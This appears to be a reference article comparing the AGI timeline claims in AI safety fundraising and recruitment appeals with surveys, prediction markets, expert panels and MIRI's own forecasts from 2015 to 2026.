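# AGI timelines in AI safety fundraising, career advice and recruitment, 2015–2026

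## What urgency claims say and how to compare them with forecasts

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Its organizations need donations and people willing to leave other work to join them. In this section, an appeal is any text that asks for donations, applications or a change of career. Many appeals include a claim or hint that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, may arrive soon. This can affect readers' decisions. For example, a student who wants to work on AGI safety has much less reason to begin a six-year doctorate if they expect AGI in four years than if they expect it in forty. Readers therefore benefit from knowing whether the people who wrote an appeal expected AGI as soon as their wording suggests.

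### The organizations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By MIRI's account, it originally aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned to that problem. It now campaigns for a halt to AI development.

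80,000 Hours gives free career advice through a website, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one calls. Its staff have ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and they announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that their new effort would go towards those risks.

University students run AI safety groups that introduce their classmates to the field, often starting with a shared reading list. According to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's July 2026 post *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring*, 37 of the top 100 US universities had such a group. Kairos funds and mentors the organizers, having taken over the funding in 2025 from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker.

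Introductory courses reach more people. The best-known provider, BlueDot Impact, grew out of reading groups at Cambridge in 2021. According to its *About us* page, more than 10,000 people have taken its free online courses. It also makes grants to people who want to change careers.

Research fellowships come a step later. MATS, one of the main ones, offered its autumn 2026 fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month and ten weeks with mentors from AI companies and nonprofits. Over 500 researchers have gone through the program since late 2021, and MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security.

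The frontier AI companies, mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable systems and also hire people to make them safe. They are in an odd position as recruiters because their stated goal, according to MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), is AI "general enough to do anything a human can do".

### Timelines as probabilities

A timeline is a person's or group's probabilities for when AGI, or a similar milestone, will arrive. People often quote it as a single year, which leaves out most of this information.

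Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster puts 10% on AGI by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2040 and 80% by the end of 2060. The median date, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2040. The last 20% covers everything after 2060, including never. This forecaster could truthfully say both "AGI could come by 2030" and "AGI will probably take over a decade". The first is true as long as a 10% chance is worth mentioning. To check the second, we can spread the 40 percentage points between 2030 and 2040 evenly, at 4 a year. The total by the end of 2036 is then 10 + (6 × 4) = 34%, which leaves 66% for later or never. (However unevenly the points are spread, the total for 2036 cannot pass the 50% set for 2040.) A fundraiser with this timeline could honestly print either sentence, but donors would get quite different impressions depending on which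 one they read.

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord puts his median for "transformative AI" at 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He defines the term loosely as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He observes that people worried about extinction talk about the world being transformed in a few years because that would matter so much if it happened, while more conservative voices reply that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord thinks both are right on his own distribution. In a podcast interview that summer, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he said that transformative AI could well come before the current US presidency ends, "but we probably won't" see it. His list of common errors includes forecasting what "could" happen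 instead of what "will".

A named year may also not be a median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. Its lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had by then moved his median to 2028. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal (single likeliest) year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Several newspapers later compared that modal year with the group's newer medians and reported that the group had retreated from its forecast. In January 2026 the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected them by comparing Kokotajlo's medians, which had moved from 2028 to December 2030. A forecaster may also think AGI is unlikely to arrive by the modal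 year. By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026 peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by then.

### Four kinds of claim

Appeals convey urgency in four ways, and they differ in how much the writer has committed to.

| Kind | Content | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Dated claim | A probability or an expectation for a year or period | "We put a 30% chance on AGI by 2032." |
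| Possibility claim | AGI "could" or "may plausibly" arrive by some date, with no probability | "AGI could arrive by 2032." |
| Undated urgency | A call to act now, with no date for AGI | "This problem is urgent and we need your help today." |
| Window claim | The coming months or years matter unusually much, whatever the date of AGI | "Governments will write their AI laws in the next two years, so gifts go furthest now." |

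Claims that give a date are the easiest to hold someone to. For example, Forethought quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027".

Possibility claims are compatible with a wide range of probabilities. When 80,000 Hours first posted its change of strategy, on 20 March 2025, it said it was "plausible" that companies would develop AGI by 2030 and added that this was "far from guaranteed". Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance could agree with that, and so could someone who gives it 60%. What probability readers take "plausible" to mean is a separate empirical question with its own evidence. The same post also made a window claim, that there was an opportunity to influence AGI "before laws and norms are set in place". That could be true even if AGI is forty years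 away. It can be checked by looking at legislatures and companies, and AGI forecasts have little bearing on it.

Some urgency claims give no date. In its call for the autumn 2026 fellowship, MATS ranks work on the dangers of powerful AI among the world's "most urgent" challenges without giving a year. Leaving the year out can be deliberate. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, have a web page answering the question *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* They write that it might take another ten years or come tomorrow, and that "we don't know how long it will take".

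Some passages fit more than one category. In *The Problem*, MIRI wrote that it "would be uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, which is a possibility claim. It also wrote that it would be "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. This commits MIRI to a probability well over half that such AI arrives within twenty years, since nobody is moderately surprised by an outcome they think likely, though MIRI gives no figure.

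### The comparison rule

Readers can judge whether an appeal matched its author's beliefs by comparing it with a forecast that the same author made about the same milestone on the same date. The appeal is ahead of the forecast if it implies an earlier date or a higher probability for AGI than the forecast gives.

Whether an urgency claim matches a forecast can depend heavily on when the claim was made. The AI Futures Project has published a year-by-year record of Kokotajlo's median forecasts for AGI, which moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2029 in August 2021 and 2027 by the end of 2022. If he had written to donors in early 2020 that AGI was as likely as not by 2030, his date would have been about 20 years earlier than his own median. The same letter in August 2021 would have been a fair report of his forecast.

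The choice of milestone can change the forecast date even more. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) and 2116 for full automation of labor. An appeal about the first milestone would look wildly exaggerated next to a forecast of the second, only because the milestones differ.

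The rule is strictest for claims that give a date. A possibility claim is more urgent than the speaker's forecast only if their published probability is close to zero, and a claim of urgency without a date can hardly exceed the forecast at all. Following one speaker over several years, to see whether the wording changes when the forecast does, is more informative for these looser claims.

Comparing an appeal with outside forecasts, from surveys, prediction sites and other experts, can give the opposite result from comparing it with its author's own forecast. In February 2024 Kokotajlo explained that he expected to need some money within three years, because that was "about when we get to 50% chance of AGI". This matched his median at the time, 2027, but was some twenty years earlier than the survey median of 2047, though the two milestones are not quite the same. A reader who knew only the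 survey might have suspected him of exaggerating, when he was reporting an unusual view accurately. Conversely, a fundraiser who privately expects AGI around 2070 but tells donors "probably by the late 2040s" matches the survey and misleads donors about what the fundraiser thinks. Only the comparison with the author's own forecast is evidence about candor, while the comparison with outside forecasts shows how widely the author's view is shared, which can help a donor decide how much to trust it.

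### Where the comparison is hard to make

The March 2025 announcement from 80,000 Hours originally said "by 2030" but now reads "within the next decade". According to a footnote, the old wording stood through January 2026, and the staff now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though they give neither period a probability above one half. Disclosing the edit is good practice, and the new wording does follow the forecast, but anyone who reads the page today could mistake it for what readers saw in 2025. Only the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum keeps the original phrase. The staff's probabilities put the median after 2030, but it could fall on either side of 2035. They also date from the 2026 edit, so they don't show what the staff would have estimated in March 2025.

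A published date may not be meant as a forecast. On its general strategy page, 80,000 Hours says that AI able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks will exist "likely by 2040", and potentially much sooner. In a footnote, it explains that it chose conservative dates so that the page would age well, and asks readers not to take them as its current view. Anyone who compared the group's other appeals with the 2040 date would conclude that they imply earlier dates than the group forecasts, which might be wrong.

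Colleagues' forecasts can differ by years, so the comparison depends on whose forecast is used. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2031, although they worked at an organization of a few people who had built their forecasting models together. By January 2026 the gap had widened to about four years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes it as normal that people with similar training, at the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. If an appeal is signed, the signer's forecast is the right one to use. An unsigned appeal from a divided staff may match the forecasts of half of them and imply an earlier date than the rest expect.

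The meaning of "AGI" also varies. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the term has no shared referent, and that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a working definition suited to their own roadmaps. If a company recruits with one definition and its chief executive forecasts with another, the two claims fail the "same milestone" condition even though both use the term "AGI". Sarma and colleagues think definitions explain some of the disagreement about dates, but say that much of it remains when the definition is held constant.

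Often an appeal can neither pass nor fail the test, because there is no forecast on record to compare it with. According to MIRI's history, its leaders grew more worried in 2017 about AI overtaking humans in the "relatively near future", which could mean five years or twenty-five. Even the AI Futures Project's record, which is unusually good, lists Kokotajlo's views for 2013 to 2017 as unknown. Its 2018 median for him, 2070, is a guess worked back from a single entry on the forecasting site Metaculus (30% by 2040).

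Later events do not fill that gap. If a fundraiser in 2018 gave AGI a 5% chance by 2027 but told donors it would probably arrive by then, and it does, the donors got good information by luck from someone who misreported their own view. If another fundraiser believed there was a 60% chance by 2025 and wrote that, the appeal was faithful even if 2025 passes without AGI. The forecast may not have been a bad one either, since it left a 40% chance of that outcome. Sincere forecasters also underestimate progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, once gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. An appeal that quoted their figure would have represented their view accurately but been badly wrong about AI progress.

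People disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that existing frontier systems already count. Ord uses a stricter definition and grants that the point is debatable. An old appeal that promised AGI by the mid-2020s now looks correct under the *Nature* definition and premature under Ord's, but the choice of definition doesn't change what its author believed when writing it.

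## What researchers and forecasters expected, 2015 to 2026

To compare an old appeal with outside opinion, we need to know what outsiders expected at the time. For 2015 to 2019, the evidence comes mostly from surveys of AI researchers. Forecasting sites, expert panels and models cover later years in more detail. The median dates in these sources range from 2026 to 2164. Some of that range reflects real disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from the choice of milestone and the form of the question.

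### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom emailed a questionnaire to about 550 people. It asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 170 people who replied (31%) gave median answers of 2022, 2040 and 2075. Müller and Bostrom reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but they had published a short version in 2014, which a fundraiser could quote in 2015.

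The largest group in the sample, 72 of the 170 people, had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that people who work on AGI may be inclined to expect it early, and that only 29 of the respondents were leading AI experts. The objection is fair, but those 29, who came from a list of the field's 100 most cited authors, gave a median of 2050, which is close to the whole sample's.

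A larger series of surveys began in 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) answered. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much more demandingly than the earlier one had, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). The harder milestone could explain the whole difference between the earlier survey's headline date of 2040 and this one's 2061, so the later date does not necessarily mean that researchers had grown more cautious.

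The date then hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers put the 50% date for a similar milestone at 2060. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the 2016 questions in summer 2022. It had 738 respondents from the same two conferences, and the HLMI date was again 2060.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and a 10% chance by 2027. The 2023 survey invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two held very similar views to the full sample, so the wider sample doesn't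 seem to explain the shift.

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, which would bias the results if researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods gives reasons to think this effect is small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and about 10% of them said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts did find that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, but they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so this skew makes the published date later, if anything. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon".

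### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. Most respondents got the HLMI question, which is about tasks. The rest were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which the researchers call full automation of labor. The 50% dates for the two questions were at least 69 years apart in all three surveys, though they should be close, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The 50% date for full automation was 2138 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023.

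Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Another is that the jobs question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would replace all workers, although the question was only about when machines would be capable of replacing them.

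Forecasts also depend on how the question asks people to state their uncertainty. Half of the respondents named the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. A consistent forecaster's answers would fit the same probability curve either way. In 2023, however, the first group reached 50% after 17 years (2040) and the second after 34 (2057). Nobody has shown which form is more accurate, so the researchers give the two equal weight.

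The published date also depends on how the analysts process the answers. They fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then average the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps call for judgment. An appeal written in 2024 could have accurately quoted 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 from the same survey.

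### Metaculus

Anyone can register and make forecasts on Metaculus, and the site displays a running median. Readers can look up the median for a particular month, which isn't possible with the surveys. Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions.

The easier question is when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system. According to The Decoder, this must be a single system that can do various things a typical college graduate finds easy. For example, it has to solve the math section of the SAT from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the early 2020s, the median forecast moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. By late 2024, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026, and in July 2026 it was 3 September 2027.

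The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened in August 2020. One of its several criteria is that the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio and are instructed to ask difficult questions. The Metaculus median was January 2032 in late 2024 and had moved earlier, to April 2030, by February 2025. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps copies of the page, recorded a median of April 2033 on 26 February 2026 and September 2032 less than three weeks later. By July 2026 the median was 8 November 2030. Because the median changed this much, anyone comparing a 2025 or 2026 appeal with Metaculus needs to know the month in which the appeal went out.

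Some of the movement may come from changes in who takes part. The number of forecasters on the harder question rose from 1,437 to about 1,800 between late 2024 and early 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) notes that a group's forecast can shift simply because its membership has changed, so it tracks individuals.

Treating Metaculus as outside opinion is also a problem. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant remarked that Metaculus users come disproportionately from communities worried about AI risk and from people who work in AI. Many AI safety fundraisers and recruiters belong to the same communities, so an appeal's agreement with Metaculus is weaker support than agreement with people who have no connection to the field.

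### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a fixed panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters' accuracy persists from year to year, but that evidence comes from questions about geopolitics.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This is a high bar, though it excludes the physical work that HLMI includes.

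The headline median dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Both groups put a median probability of 80% on that. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without the assumption, their probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 50%). It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, or about 2057. This date is approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately, but quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts seem to expect AGI about seven years earlier than they do.

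The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists to predict each other's views. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen. The panel might not agree until some time after AGI was built. Answers to questions of this kind are easy to misreport. The institute's first report on the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, carries a correction because readers noticed that it had described a prediction about other panelists' views as a direct forecast.

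### Forecasts from models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it might take to train "transformative AI" and when someone could afford it. She defined transformative AI as software that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. Her median estimate was around 2050, which she says was close to her overall view at the time. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that her timelines had become considerably shorter.

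The AI Futures Project starts its forecasts from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long various software tasks take human experts, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. The project used the trend in this measure to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, which it defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It bases its forecasts for later milestones on that prediction.

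The project's forecasters lengthened their AGI timelines during 2025. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland then shortened theirs in 2026. In its next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project said its timelines were slightly shorter than before and its model and evidence noticeably better. Metaculus timelines changed in much the same way, lengthening in 2025 and shortening in 2026. These shifts aren't independent evidence, since both groups follow the same news and probably read each other's forecasts.

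### How accurate they have been

Among the forecasts we can now check, the larger errors were mostly underestimates. In 2022 superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, rising to only $100 million by 2030. Cotra's 2020 report had predicted billion-dollar runs in 2025. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* compared these figures and concluded that most of the world, including superforecasters, had "massively underestimated" AI progress in the 2020s.

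Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in mathematics. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, though another participant in the discussion read their tournament results as implying at least 5%. People in AI safety did a little better, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano still gave it only 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky 16%.

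The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years after the survey. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had been more open to the possibility but disagreed widely. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of them put the chance of such a result by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter at 30%.

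Even short-range forecasts can become outdated quickly. In spring 2026, the panel's experts predicted that the best AI would have a time horizon of 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Some forecasts have also been too early. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was once January 2026, and that month passed with the question still open. The 10% dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey (2022) and the 2016 survey (2025) have also passed without machines that fully meet either definition. These two misses are only weak evidence against the surveys, because an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. A missed median is stronger evidence, but a single one is still weak evidence about Metaculus as a whole.

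People who expect AGI early have also made some good short-range forecasts. Half of the respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025 expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the respondents, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals of a kind common in the AI safety community. As a group they were about right on benchmark scores, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. This record gives their views on the near future some weight, but it is less useful for judging their 2030 date, since someone who expects AGI in 2045 could have predicted the same scores for 2025.

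The record gives a reason to suspect that the older survey dates were too late, but it isn't enough to estimate by how many years. HLMI includes every physical task, and success in mathematics is poor evidence about how soon machines will be able to do tasks such as wiring a house.

### What "short" and "long" meant

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have shifted along with the forecasts. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. Those with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years or so. Toner mentions an 8,500-word post from 2016 arguing that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%.

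Much longer timelines used to be common. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose never, according to figures that Müller and Bostrom later published.

Toner writes that by 2025 industry leaders and traditional skeptics had converged on a range of about three to twenty years. Forethought now uses Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as its example of someone with long timelines, because his median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. In 2016 a forecast of 20 years would have put him at the edge of the "short" camp. The term "short timelines" may therefore mean different things in appeals from 2016 and 2025.

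Toner's range leaves out a lot of people. One commenter on the essay wrote that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed at the idea that AI might soon take over their jobs, and that one had replied "not in our lifetimes". A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put about 60% of their probability, on the calculation above, on AGI arriving after 2050 or never, well outside Toner's twenty years.

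### Which yardstick to use

The table gives 50% dates by the year in which people made their forecasts.

| Year | Source | Sample | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 people in four groups | Most human professions | 2040 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 machine learning authors | HLMI; full automation of labor | 2061; 2138 |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | Machine learning researchers | Every or almost every human task | 2060 |
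| 2020 | Cotra | One analyst | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 machine learning authors | HLMI; full automation of labor | 2060; 2164 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI authors | HLMI; full automation of labor | 2047; 2116 |
| Late 2024 | Metaculus | 1,437 forecasters | General AI system | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | Metaculus | 1,499 forecasters | General AI system | April 2030 |
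| February 2026 | Longterm Wiki's copy of Metaculus | About 1,800 forecasters | General AI system | April 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Experts; superforecasters | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2050; 2047 (if before 2100) |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Forecasters on the site | General AI system | November 2030 |

An appeal should be compared with forecasts available when it was written. For 2015 and 2016, the comparison is Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040, though their milestone was loose and their sample mixed. The 2016 survey, which gave 2061, came out in May 2017 and remained the main one until August 2022. The 2019 survey doesn't help much here because its results appeared only in 2022. From August 2022 through the end of 2023, the date to use is 2060, and from January 2024 it is the 2023 survey's 2047. For 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's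 panel is a better guide to what experts thought, because the 2023 survey was old by then.

The milestone a forecast refers to matters as much as the year it gives. The panel's definition suits appeals about AI that can do intellectual work, which is what most people now mean by AGI. HLMI suits claims about machines replacing all human labor. The AI Futures Project's model is the closest match for appeals that depend on AI automating its own development, but it comes from inside the AI safety community, so it isn't evidence that outsiders agree.

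If an appeal names a year, the relevant figure is the probability of AGI by that year. Metaculus users, for example, would have agreed with a letter from July 2026 saying that AGI was as likely as not by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 (25% of 80%), so their figure for 2030 must have been lower.

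## MIRI's fundraisers and its own timelines, 2015 to 2019

MIRI held public fundraisers every year from 2015 to 2019, including two in 2015. It also published a few statements about when its staff expected AGI. In 2015 and 2016 its appeals sounded less urgent than its forecasts. In 2017 its staff came to think AGI was nearer, and from then on its fundraising posts gave no dates. This record does not support the suspicion that MIRI exaggerated how close AGI was in order to raise money.

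### 2015: "sometime this century"

Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director in June 2015 and launched a fundraiser the next month. MIRI (2015) announced it on its blog on 17 July without giving any date for AGI. But in a longer version for the Effective Altruism Forum, Soares (2015) wrote that most top AI researchers expected that, if the field continued to advance, software would start to rival and surpass human intelligence across the board "sometime this century".

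This claim gives a date range, but a loose one of 85 years, and it reports what other people expected. MIRI gave its own view in an FAQ that Soares linked to, published on 31 July as part of the same campaign. The FAQ cited the 29 leading experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey, who gave a 10% chance that a machine would be able to do most human professions by 2023, 50% by 2048 and 90% by 2080. Müller and Bostrom's later write-up has 2050 as the middle date. Most MIRI researchers roughly agreed with the 2023 and 2048 dates, but thought AI could arrive well after 2080. MIRI last revised the FAQ in September 2016, so donors in summer 2015 may have read slightly different wording.

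Soares had also given his own forecast on the forum five weeks before the launch. Asked for his AI timeline, he replied "Eventually", then offered a 90% confidence interval of "maybe 5 to 80 years", or 2020 to 2095, assuming no global catastrophe. He added that this meant he didn't know. If he left 5% on each side of the interval, he thought AI was about 95% likely to arrive by 2095, so he could say "this century" with few reservations.

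MIRI's fundraising appeal therefore did not suggest earlier dates than its own forecast. MIRI could have honestly led with the more alarming fact that most of its researchers saw roughly a 10% chance of human-level AI within eight years, but it put this in the fourth answer of an FAQ. Predictions from outside MIRI gave similar dates. AI Impacts, a research project that MIRI hosted, had collected about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI. In its *Predictions of Human-Level AI Timelines* (2015), the medians for predictions made since 2000 mostly fall between 2030 and 2055.

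The most urgent language in the appeal was about the state of the field. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, companies and safety groups. An open letter and a grants program worth about $11 million followed. Soares warned that this momentum might dissipate over the next few years, or that researchers might spend it all on short-term projects such as safer drones and driverless cars. He wrote that "time is of the essence" if people wanted to build on those early discussions.

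In MIRI's *Why Now Matters*, published three days after the launch, Soares wrote that he would very likely take $10 million today over $20 million in five years. On his view, a donor should give immediately unless waiting would earn at least about 15% a year (1.149⁵ ≈ 2). AGI dates can't explain much of this preference, since his own interval gave AI only about a 5% chance of arriving within those five years. He argued that some very big funders might well enter the field by 2020, which would make each dollar less scarce, and that a small group could still influence what the new field worked on.

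He turned out to be right about the money, at least for MIRI. Its budget rose from $1.65 million in 2015 to around $6 million in 2019, and in 2018 Soares said funding was less of a bottleneck than before. MIRI softened its claim that the current year mattered most once the money arrived, which counts in its favor because fundraisers always have a reason to make that claim. In its December 2017 appeal, it told long-time supporters that this might be a better year than usual to fund other projects, though it knew of none that would use extra money better.

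MIRI also tried to stop readers from inferring a date. In *When AI Accelerates AI*, an August 2015 post for the same campaign, MIRI argued that AI able to match human scientists would probably come during a period of unusually fast progress, as either its cause or its result. Anyone who waited for clear signs of AGI before starting safety research might then run out of time. But MIRI noted that people often confuse this idea with the claim that AGI is imminent, and that some reasons to expect a speedup could also mean AGI is further away than many researchers think. For example, if AGI is very hard to build, its inventors may first need other technologies that accelerate research. AGI would then arrive late but suddenly.

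The winter appeal went slightly further than the summer one. In December, MIRI (2015) wrote that most leading researchers expected the best AI algorithms to begin "strongly outperforming humans this century" in most cognitive tasks. The survey dates in the FAQ are for a lower bar, machines about as good as a typical worker. The same experts gave superintelligence a 75% chance of following within 30 years of that point, so MIRI's sentence was a reasonable reading of the survey, though it combined two answers. The sentence didn't overstate MIRI's own view either, because MIRI's researchers expected the step from human-level to superhuman AI to be faster than the experts did.

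### 2016: "15 years away, or 150 years"

MIRI ran a single fundraiser in 2016, starting on 16 September. Soares's appeal based the case for working on AI on four claims, including that smarter-than-human AI is hard to predict. On this point MIRI cited the Open Philanthropy Project and told donors that such AI "could be 15 years away, or 150 years".

This is a claim about what is possible, and it allows for both early and late AI. The nearer date is 2031. MIRI updated its FAQ two days after the fundraiser opened and still wrote that most of its researchers roughly accepted a 10% chance of AI by 2023 and a 50% chance by 2048. A straight line between those points rises by 1.6 percentage points a year, which gives 10 + (8 × 1.6) ≈ 23% by 2031. Donors who took "15 years" as the earliest realistic date would have thought AI before 2031 very unlikely, when MIRI's researchers gave it nearly one chance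 in four. For the second year running, the appeal sounded less urgent than the researchers' forecast, though Soares probably chose the two numbers only to show how open the question was.

He did argue against waiting. He wrote that progress would probably accelerate as AI approached human ability, leaving little time to change research directions once "the finish line is in sight". This argument for urgency gave no date and repeated the speedup argument from 2015.

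On 12 October MIRI (2016) held a question session on the forum to accompany the appeal, and two researchers brought up AGI timing. Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's new machine learning program, explained why MIRI had moved into that area. One of her reasons was that early-AGI scenarios are more neglected, because people will have done less safety research by the time AGI arrives. She could believe this and still think early AGI unlikely. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, asked what would make him give up on MIRI, described a case in which its research was too slow and his estimates of the "time until game-changing AI" were small enough. Neither named a year, so a donor reading these answers would learn that the researchers had timelines that could affect their plans, but not what those timelines were.

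### 2017: a new forecast and an appeal without a year

In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published in April 2017, MIRI announced that its senior staff now considered shorter timelines more likely than before. One reason was that AI research was attracting more money and probably more talent. DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading groups had also made AGI their stated goal, and research groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability. Another reason was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the game Go, which had gone within months from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best. MIRI was impressed that existing techniques had met so few obstacles, and it now expected that matching humans in other areas would take fewer conceptual breakthroughs.

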